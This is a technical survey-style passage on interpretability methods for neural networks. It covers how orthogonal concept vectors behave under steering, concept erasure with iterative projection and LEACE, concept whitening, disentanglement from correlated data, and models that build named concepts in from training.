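Rane and colleagues interpret the outcome's share as a stand-in for useful features missing from the list. An analyst who followed them would conclude that this network had mostly learned something other than the three signs. Leaving the outcome off the list would solve the problem for this network. But if a network had learned an unlisted feature, every listed concept correlated with the outcome could then get credit for that feature.

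Even a perfect division of a hidden layer's variance would not give the network's sensitivity to each concept, because variance shares ignore the output weights. Shares of the output's variance do describe what the network computes, but they have no sign, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score for melanoma. The labels that ICON requires are also enough to fit a joint regression. The sensitivity along the resulting direction has a sign, and computing it doesn't require deciding how to divide the shared variance.

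## Do orthogonal concept vectors have independent effects when a model is edited?

A sensitivity predicts how a small change in the activations would affect the output. Researchers also change the activations directly, either by adding a concept vector to steer the network or by removing the component along that vector. If two concept vectors are orthogonal, moving the activations along one leaves the component along the other unchanged. But the second concept can still change in the output, because later layers may use a different vector from the analyst's to detect it.

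The network with overlapping encoding directions shows how. It encodes concept 1 along (1, 0.5) and concept 2 along (0.5, 1), and later layers can recover the concepts perfectly with the readouts (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3). The dot product of a step with a readout gives the change in that concept:

| Step intended to add concept 1 | Change in concept 1 | Change in concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), the encoding direction | 1 | 0 |
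| (1, 0), from symmetric orthogonalisation | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| (0.6, −0.3), from Gram–Schmidt with v₂ kept | 1 | −0.8 |

The encoding directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, yet a step along either one does not change the other concept. However, both orthogonalised steps suppress concept 2. For the effects to be independent, the encoding direction for concept 1 must be orthogonal to the direction used to read concept 2. The angle between the two encoding directions does not matter.

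Even this condition is sufficient only if the later layers are linear. Suppose a later neuron drives the expression of concept 2, and outputs the amount by which the sum of two activations exceeds 1, or zero if the sum is below 1. Starting from (0, 0.5), a step of 0.5 along the first axis leaves the neuron's output at 0, but a step of 1 raises it to 0.5.

### Reading and writing directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for changing it. They compared a whole family of directions:

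w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two groups of examples. When λ is very large, w is the difference of means. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, as classifier weights do.

The experiments used three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model. Because a larger push generally has larger effects, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept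 and layer.

For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts.

Some vectors that represent a concept fail to change even that concept as intended when used to steer a model. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports steering models with vectors for 53 concepts. The researchers then fed the resulting text back to the unsteered model and measured its activations along the same vector. These moved in the intended direction for 48 concepts in a model with 32 billion parameters, but for only 36 in one with 7 billion.

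### Steering one of four concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects by steering one concept and measuring several. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often by repeating sentences that had both.

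Mueller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find directions for these concepts in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder's encoder converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any one input. Its decoder then reconstructs the activations from the features. Training uses no concept labels, but researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. Mueller and colleagues compared several designs. A ReLU autoencoder sets features below a threshold to zero. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the largest features. The type they call an SSAE learns from the differences between the activations of paired inputs.

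The features looked well separated when judged by their correlations with the labels. Most predicted only one concept, although a classifier generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance at detecting a concept.

For the steering test, the researchers chose the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A classifier on the model's last layer then measured the change in every concept. They defined selectivity as the size of the effect on the intended value divided by the summed sizes of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. The table gives average selectivity for two levels of correlation in the autoencoder's training data:

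| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

On average, the combined side effects exceeded the intended effect in every case. The four concepts have eleven values, so the sum includes seven to nine side effects if all the values count. A selectivity of 0.29 then means that the average side effect was about 0.4 to 0.5 times the intended effect. A few features had much higher selectivities, above 1.

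As correlation increased, selectivity fell clearly in only one of the six comparisons and rose in four. The language models stayed the same and only the data for the autoencoders changed, so correlated examples were probably not the main cause of the side effects. Steering at five times the maximum may have contributed, since this is far outside a feature's normal range.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), and they call such features disjoint. Interactions between features therefore can't explain the side effects. It seems more likely that later layers use a single feature's direction to compute several concepts. The features had also been chosen for how well they detected a concept, and the paper cites an earlier finding that few features both detect a concept and control it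 in the output.

They warn that optimising features for orthogonality may not recover independent mechanisms. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because disjointness is defined by effects adding up rather than by directions being orthogonal. *PERSONA* (2026) provides a closer example because its personality vectors were already nearly orthogonal. Steering towards "nervous" raised that trait's score from 13.0 to 96.8, but also raised "careless" from 2.8 to 18.2. The paper describes this as well targeted, which is fair because the side effect was less than a fifth of the main effect, but the two traits did not move independently.

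### Steering with orthogonalised vectors

Small angles between vectors can still cause problems when someone adjusts several traits at once. Erogullari and colleagues found that an orthogonalised "necktie" vector changed the rest of a face less than the original vector did, and several studies later tried something similar with language models in 2026.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* uses "orthogonalise" to mean a change of coordinates. If the columns of U are the steering vectors, the method finds coordinates z such that Uz is the part of the activations that lies in their span. It then changes one coordinate and converts the result back. Raising the first coordinate still moves the activations along the original first vector, even if that vector has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the second. The new coordinates change only the measurement, since each one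 is unaffected by movement along the other vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the method would edit along (1, 0.5) and measure that vector's coordinate by taking the dot product with (4/3, −2/3).

The method also sets a trait to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. To measure interference, the researchers varied the strength of a second trait and recorded the standard deviation of the first trait's score. These are the averages for strongly overlapping pairs, such as "power" and "coordination":

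| Method | Variation caused by the second trait |
|---|---|
| Add both vectors | 1.51 |
| Set levels in turn, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Set levels in turn, measured trait last | 0.36 |
| Set levels in orthogonalised coordinates | 0.83 |

Orthogonalised coordinates reduced the interference by 45 percent compared with adding the vectors. Setting levels in turn, without orthogonalising, did slightly better when averaged over the two positions (0.67), but the results depended on the order, which orthogonalising prevented. When truthfulness, toxicity and bias were steered together, the orthogonalised version scored 1 to 5.5 percentage points lower than the plain one on all three tests, though both improved on the unsteered model.

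Sycophancy and warmth were harder to separate. Steering a model away from sycophancy lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5 percent. Also steering it towards warmth raised the score to 30 percent with ordinary addition and 43 percent with the new method. The paper attributes the remaining loss partly to training examples that showed both traits, another case of correlated data.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried to separate a model's tendency to change its answer when a user objects without giving a reason from its tendency to change it when a user supplies evidence. The steering directions for the two behaviours were positively aligned, and suppressing the first behaviour often weakened the second. Orthogonalising the directions made steering more selective on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but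 the gains were modest and depended on the model.

*GEMS* (2026) reports a clearer benefit for vectors with cosine similarities between 0.74 and 0.87. In later layers, where no steering took place, the signals of the separate vectors survived better when the researchers orthogonalised the vectors before adding them. This result concerns the model's activations and does not by itself show that the effects on the text became independent.

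### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. Researchers use it to stop a model from relying on a concept such as gender, or to find out whether the model relied on that concept. The simplest method is orthogonal projection, which subtracts each activation vector's component along the concept vector.

An early method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's weights, and repeats this until detection fails. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this can destroy information the task needs. In its example, one axis encodes a person's profession and the other encodes gender. The gender axis alone can separate the two groups perfectly. But if profession also separates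 the examples nearest the boundary, a classifier that maximises its margin will use both axes, and projecting out its weights will mix gender into the profession axis. Further projections shrink the activations and can eventually remove everything.

The test used classifiers trained not to use the concept, so removing it correctly should have had no effect. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. After the removal, the classifier's accuracy was at chance whenever the task and concept labels were correlated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

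Stopping the projections early could be worse. In a synthetic dataset where the task and concept labels agreed for 80 percent of sentences, the original classifier ignored the concept. By the time accuracy began to drop, after several projections, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. A fall in accuracy after erasure is therefore poor evidence that the original model used the concept.

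Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated projections with a single formula. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average activations. For a yes-or-no concept, this means removing the difference of means v. An edit that does so has the form

a − [u · (a − μ)] v, with u · v = 1

where μ is the average activation. The vector v determines the direction in which each point moves, and u determines how far. An orthogonal projection uses the same direction for both, so u is proportional to v. LEACE makes u proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is now the covariance of all the activations. This gives the smallest average squared change of any linear erasure. It is called an oblique projection because the points do not move at right angles to the surface on which they land.

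If the covariance matrices are invertible, the vector u is the same detector that Sadeghi and Becker's formula gives as λ approaches zero. LEACE therefore detects the concept with a classifier-like direction and edits the representation along the difference of means.

The network with correlated labels shows what this does. It encodes the concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a label correlation of 0.5, and its output depends only on concept 2. The table gives the effect of erasing concept 1, where "response" means the change in output when someone adds one concept and leaves the other fixed:

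| Edit | Average squared change | Response to concept 1 | Response to concept 2 | Concept 1 still detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Project out the encoding direction (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | Yes, through concept 2 |
| Project out the difference of means | 0.35 | −0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| LEACE | 0.31 | −0.5 | 1 | No |

LEACE makes a smaller change than the orthogonal projection and fully preserves the response to concept 2. But an output that ignored concept 1 now falls when concept 1 is added. This is unavoidable when removing all linear information about concept 1, because the concepts are correlated and the edit has to cancel the evidence that concept 2 provides about concept 1. Projecting out the encoding direction removes only concept 1's own contribution, which doesn't change the network's behaviour but also doesn't erase the information.

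Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several trained language models, and LEACE impaired prediction much less than an orthogonal projection called SAL. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing random directions had no effect. They conclude that using SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech. LEACE could also exaggerate this dependence, though less, because it too removes information that other concepts share with parts of speech.

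When LEACE removed gender from representations of short biographies, it also did little harm to a classifier that predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to AUROC, which depends on how examples rank and so can differ from 0.5 even when the averages are equal. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task's label.

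LEACE weakens the case for making concept vectors orthogonal for its own sake. It is an orthogonal projection only after whitening, so which directions count as orthogonal depends on how the data vary, not on the original axes. Rescaling a neuron changes the result of an ordinary projection but not the effect of LEACE on the output. Whitening suits erasure, which targets the label's correlations, but it doesn't repair concept vectors, because an explanation needs to exclude those correlations.

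### Collateral damage and conditional correction

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how much projecting out a concept reduces classification accuracy on images that do not contain it. Their classifier used DINOv2's representations of CelebA faces to predict whether a person was male. Removing an attribute's difference-of-means vector lowered accuracy on faces without that attribute by an average of 15.3 percentage points, while removing a support vector machine's weight vector lowered it by 0.02.

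Removing classifier weights may do little damage partly because it removes little of the concept. In another test, the researchers added watermarks that caused misclassifications, so they knew what accuracy a successful removal should restore. They used a different image network, SigLIP, and two pairs of classes. Removing the support vector machine's weights left 39 and 69 percent of the lost accuracy unrecovered, compared with 11 and 19 percent for the difference of means. These vectors came from pairs of images with and without the watermark, so other concepts could hardly confound them.

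In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva and colleagues responded to such damage by correcting the network only when necessary. The network first classifies the image as usual. If it predicts a class associated with a known artefact, and a separate classifier detects that artefact, the method projects out the artefact's vector and runs the remaining layers again. The method can also use either condition alone.

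They tested this on cartoon birds with ten planted artefacts and on photographs of skin lesions with three natural ones, including plasters and skin markings. The table gives the percentage of images without artefacts that each network classified correctly:

| Dataset and network | No correction | Always correct | Correct if both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 |
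| Birds, VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

Constant correction worked very badly on the birds, even though the researchers recommend difference-of-means vectors computed from paired images. In one test, such a vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the true change in activations, compared with 0.56 for a vector from ordinary samples. A good direction for changing activations was evidently not enough, because the projection also used the vector to measure the artefact, and images without the artefact varied considerably along it.

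Conditional correction prevents most of this damage because it leaves clean images unchanged, but it can also skip images that need correcting. When every skin image contained an artificial reflection, VGG16 was 20.1 percent accurate without correction, 56.8 percent with constant correction and only 27.4 percent when both conditions had to hold. When the method does correct an image, it applies the same projection as before, so it can still remove valid concepts.

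## Does separating concepts during training avoid the problem?

Orthogonalising concept vectors after training, as Erogullari and colleagues did, leaves the network unchanged. Another approach is to train the network to separate named concepts, which removes the need to estimate their directions afterwards. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) introduced an influential method of this kind in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*.

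### Whitening a layer, then rotating it

Chen and colleagues point out that the activations of an ordinary network may lie far from the origin, or stretch out along one direction. Vectors for unrelated concepts can then point almost the same way. Concept whitening reshapes the layer in three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Multiply by a matrix W for which WᵀW is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. Every axis then has a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated.
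3. Rotate the result so that examples of the first concept have high values on the first axis, examples of the second concept on the second axis, and so on.

Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the third step can use the rotation that gives each concept's examples the highest average value on that concept's axis. Axes that aren't assigned a concept are left unlabelled.

Training alternates between two tasks. The network learns to classify from ordinary batches of images while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches, examples of the concepts update the rotation while everything else stays fixed. The module replaces a batch-normalisation layer, a common component that centres and rescales activations but does not decorrelate them. For an already trained network, one more pass through the data was enough.

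The change had little effect on accuracy. On Places365, a collection of photographs of places, the accuracy of four networks changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. For example, ResNet18 fell from 54.5 to 53.9 percent, and ResNet50 rose from 54.7 to 54.9 percent.

In a test with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.05 with concept whitening and about 0.74 in an ordinary network. The similarity stayed at about 0.74 when the ordinary network was also trained to classify the concepts, so good detection alone did not separate them. Some of the difference may come from centring, because points clustered far from the origin all lie in similar directions.

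Chen and colleagues used objects such as airplanes and beds as concepts and cropped them out of their surroundings, which removed much of the context that makes concepts occur together. They acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest instead giving related concepts a group of axes that are allowed to correlate with one another, and decorrelating only the groups from each other.

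### Correlated concepts on uncorrelated axes

Beards and maleness are correlated in photographs of faces. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, so one axis can't track "beard" exactly while another tracks "male" exactly.

The size of the unavoidable error follows from treating correlations as angles. For variables with a variance of 1, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. Two concepts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore 60 degrees apart, while whitened axes are 90 degrees apart. Together, the two axes must miss their concepts by at least 30 degrees:

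| Rotation | Correlation of axis 1 with concept 1 | Correlation of axis 2 with concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 tracks its concept exactly | 1 | 0.87 |
| The axes share the error equally | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.97 looks harmless, but the sensitivities show a larger error. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two labels, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the layer encodes only these concepts and there is no noise, the axes that share the error are

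z₁ = 1.12c₁ − 0.30c₂

z₂ = 1.12c₂ − 0.30c₁

Adding concept 2 alone therefore lowers the value along the axis named after concept 1. Solving the equations gives c₂ = 0.97z₂ + 0.26z₁, so an output that depends only on concept 2 has a false sensitivity of 0.26 along the first axis. In the running example, the uncorrected vector had a false sensitivity of 0.45, and symmetric orthogonalisation after whitening also left 0.26.

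Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, worked out a similar case with noise. Each of two measurements contained one concept plus noise, and the concepts had a correlation of 0.8. They compared three ways of estimating the concepts, and tested each again on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated:

| Requirement on the estimates | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
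|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Requiring independence leads to whitening followed by a rotation. The resulting estimate of the first concept is 1.07 times the first measurement minus 0.46 times the second, even though the second measurement contained nothing of the first concept. Optimising for accuracy alone causes the opposite mistake, adding some of the second measurement because the correlation between the concepts helps compensate for noise.

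Conditional independence requires the two estimates to be unrelated only among examples that have the same label for one of the concepts. The estimates can then be as correlated as the concepts are, and in this case each depends only on its own measurement. Like joint regression, the method needs labels for the concepts that occur together.

### What whitened axes still contain

Even a whitened axis that detects its concept well can also contain information about other concepts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept-whitening network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is 1" and another with "is 2". The network passed the original tests of separation, but a small additional network could use any single axis to classify the digit as 1, 2 or 3 with over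 95 percent accuracy.

This was possible because each axis of an image network is a map with a value for every position in the picture. The original tests reduced each map to one number, but later layers can use the whole map. Uncorrelated values can also depend on each other nonlinearly.

The explanation was also misleading. Both digits matter equally to the task, but the network's final weights were 0.874 for the "is 1" axis and 0.056 for the "is 2" axis, so someone who read only the named axes would have concluded that twos hardly mattered. These weights come from a single training run, and the layer had six unnamed axes that could also have carried evidence of a 2.

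*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fairer test for correlated concepts. It compares a learned concept with its true label on how well each predicts the other concepts, so it does not penalise real correlations. Concept whitening scored no better than methods trained without concept labels, and sometimes worse.

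Concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the class from those predictions, had the purest concepts but can still pick up shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75 percent of the training images a background colour specific to the image's class. On images without these colours, the bottleneck model still predicted the concepts accurately but predicted the class poorly. Its concept values had apparently carried information about the background.

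Researchers have kept adapting concept whitening. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) preserves relations between broader and narrower concepts, and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the method to materials. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead models the dependencies between concepts. It found no sign that the concept values carried extra information about the class, but its tests would not detect a "beard" value that also responds to whether the person is male.

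### Learning from correlated data

Researchers who study disentangled representations often try to give each property of an image its own entry in a short code, usually without labels. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when two properties are correlated. They trained 4,260 variational autoencoders with a penalty that favours independent entries.

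They prove that if such a model has independent entries and perfectly reproduces the distribution of correlated data, its code must be entangled. A fully disentangled code would also generate combinations that the data lack.

The next table gives entanglement scores for pictures of simple 3D shapes in which object size was correlated with viewing angle. A smaller spread means a stronger correlation.

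| Pair of properties | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Size and viewing angle, corrected with 100 labels | 0.17 | 0.10 | Not reported | Not reported |

When the two properties were strongly correlated, one entry typically tracked how they changed together, and another tracked departures from that trend. The effect was smaller on two other datasets.

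Träuble and colleagues corrected a model after training. They used a few labelled images to find the two entangled entries, fitted a regression to predict the true properties from those entries, and replaced the entries with the predictions. With 100 labels, they got most of the improvement they got with 10,000. Linear regression failed when the correlated properties were spread over more than two entries, or when a property such as colour had no natural order, but nonlinear regression helped in these cases.

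Träuble and colleagues got better results by training models on pairs of images that differed in one property, without telling the models which one. Many of these models separated the properties perfectly, even though the pairs followed the correlation. Such pairs are hard to obtain for ordinary photographs, but the researchers suggest that neighbouring video frames could sometimes provide them.

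Other methods replace independence with a weaker assumption. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) assumes only that every combination of values is possible, however rare. The E2 version of Elements would violate this, because it contains no red squares. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires the entries of the code to change the output in mutually orthogonal directions. This recovered dependent concepts in its experiments, often almost perfectly. Concepts that alter the same pixels, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", might violate the requirement, but correlated labels do not.

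### Separating one direction with noise

A small exploratory project tried to separate one direction from other features by fine-tuning with noise added along that direction. The noise is zero when the current activations are orthogonal to the direction or point exactly the same way, and greatest when they partly overlap with it. Features that overlap with the direction therefore become harder to reconstruct, and training rotates them away from it.

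The experiments used toy autoencoders. One encoded five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Fine-tuning made the chosen feature orthogonal to two of the others, but the network stopped encoding the remaining two. In larger networks, with up to 1,600 features, the chosen feature also became more orthogonal to the rest. Test error rose steadily with the amount of noise, though only slightly at the recommended level.

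The method stopped working when more than about one feature was active per input on average. This is a serious limitation because real images and sentences contain many concepts at once. The features in the toy data were also independent, so the experiments did not test correlated concepts.

### Concepts built into a language model

The largest recent test is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled its training text using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model predicts a token (a word or part of a word), a module writes the activations as a sum of three parts:

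activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept adds a learned vector, multiplied by the concept's estimated strength, to a sum. The score for each possible token is a linear function of this sum, so a concept's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly, without a probe dataset.

The model's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. These results are much stronger evidence than those from toy autoencoders that large models can include named concepts.

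The exact sum is weaker evidence that the concepts are separate, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The sum is exact even if a concept's estimated strength does not match its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. They penalise dependence between the known concepts as a group and the unknown ones, but not between one known concept and another. If two labels often occur together, this penalty does not prevent the estimated strength of one from responding to the other.

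### A different model

All of these methods explain the network they produce, as *ConceptBasis* does. Suppose a hospital discovers that its classifier missed several melanomas last year and wants to know whether the classifier relied on the microscope frame in the pictures. Fine-tuning the classifier with a whitening layer might preserve its accuracy but change how much it uses the frame. An explanation that is correct for the fine-tuned network could then be wrong about last year's diagnoses.

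Two networks can be equally accurate and have opposite concept sensitivities. In the E3 version of Elements, red and triangle always go together, so one network could respond only to colour and another only to shape, and their predictions could still be identical on every image in the dataset.

An analyst could keep the network's behaviour unchanged by whitening and rotating a layer's activations, then undoing both operations before the next layer. The explanation would then describe the original network, but the named axes would be another set of vectors chosen after training. In the example above, they would still give concept 1 a false sensitivity of 0.26.

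This objection matters much less for a model that is not yet in use or that its owner can replace. The explanation only has to be true of the model that will make the decisions. If a more interpretable model is equally accurate, the owner may have little reason to keep the old one. Chen and colleagues argue for building interpretability into the model, because methods applied after training rely on structure that the model was never trained to have.

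Judging such a replacement requires checking its errors on rare combinations of concepts, because overall accuracy can hide them. Funke and colleagues trained networks to recognise "male" and "smiling" in celebrity photographs selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. The ordinary network failed on 49 percent of the men who were not smiling, while the one trained for conditional independence failed on 25 percent.
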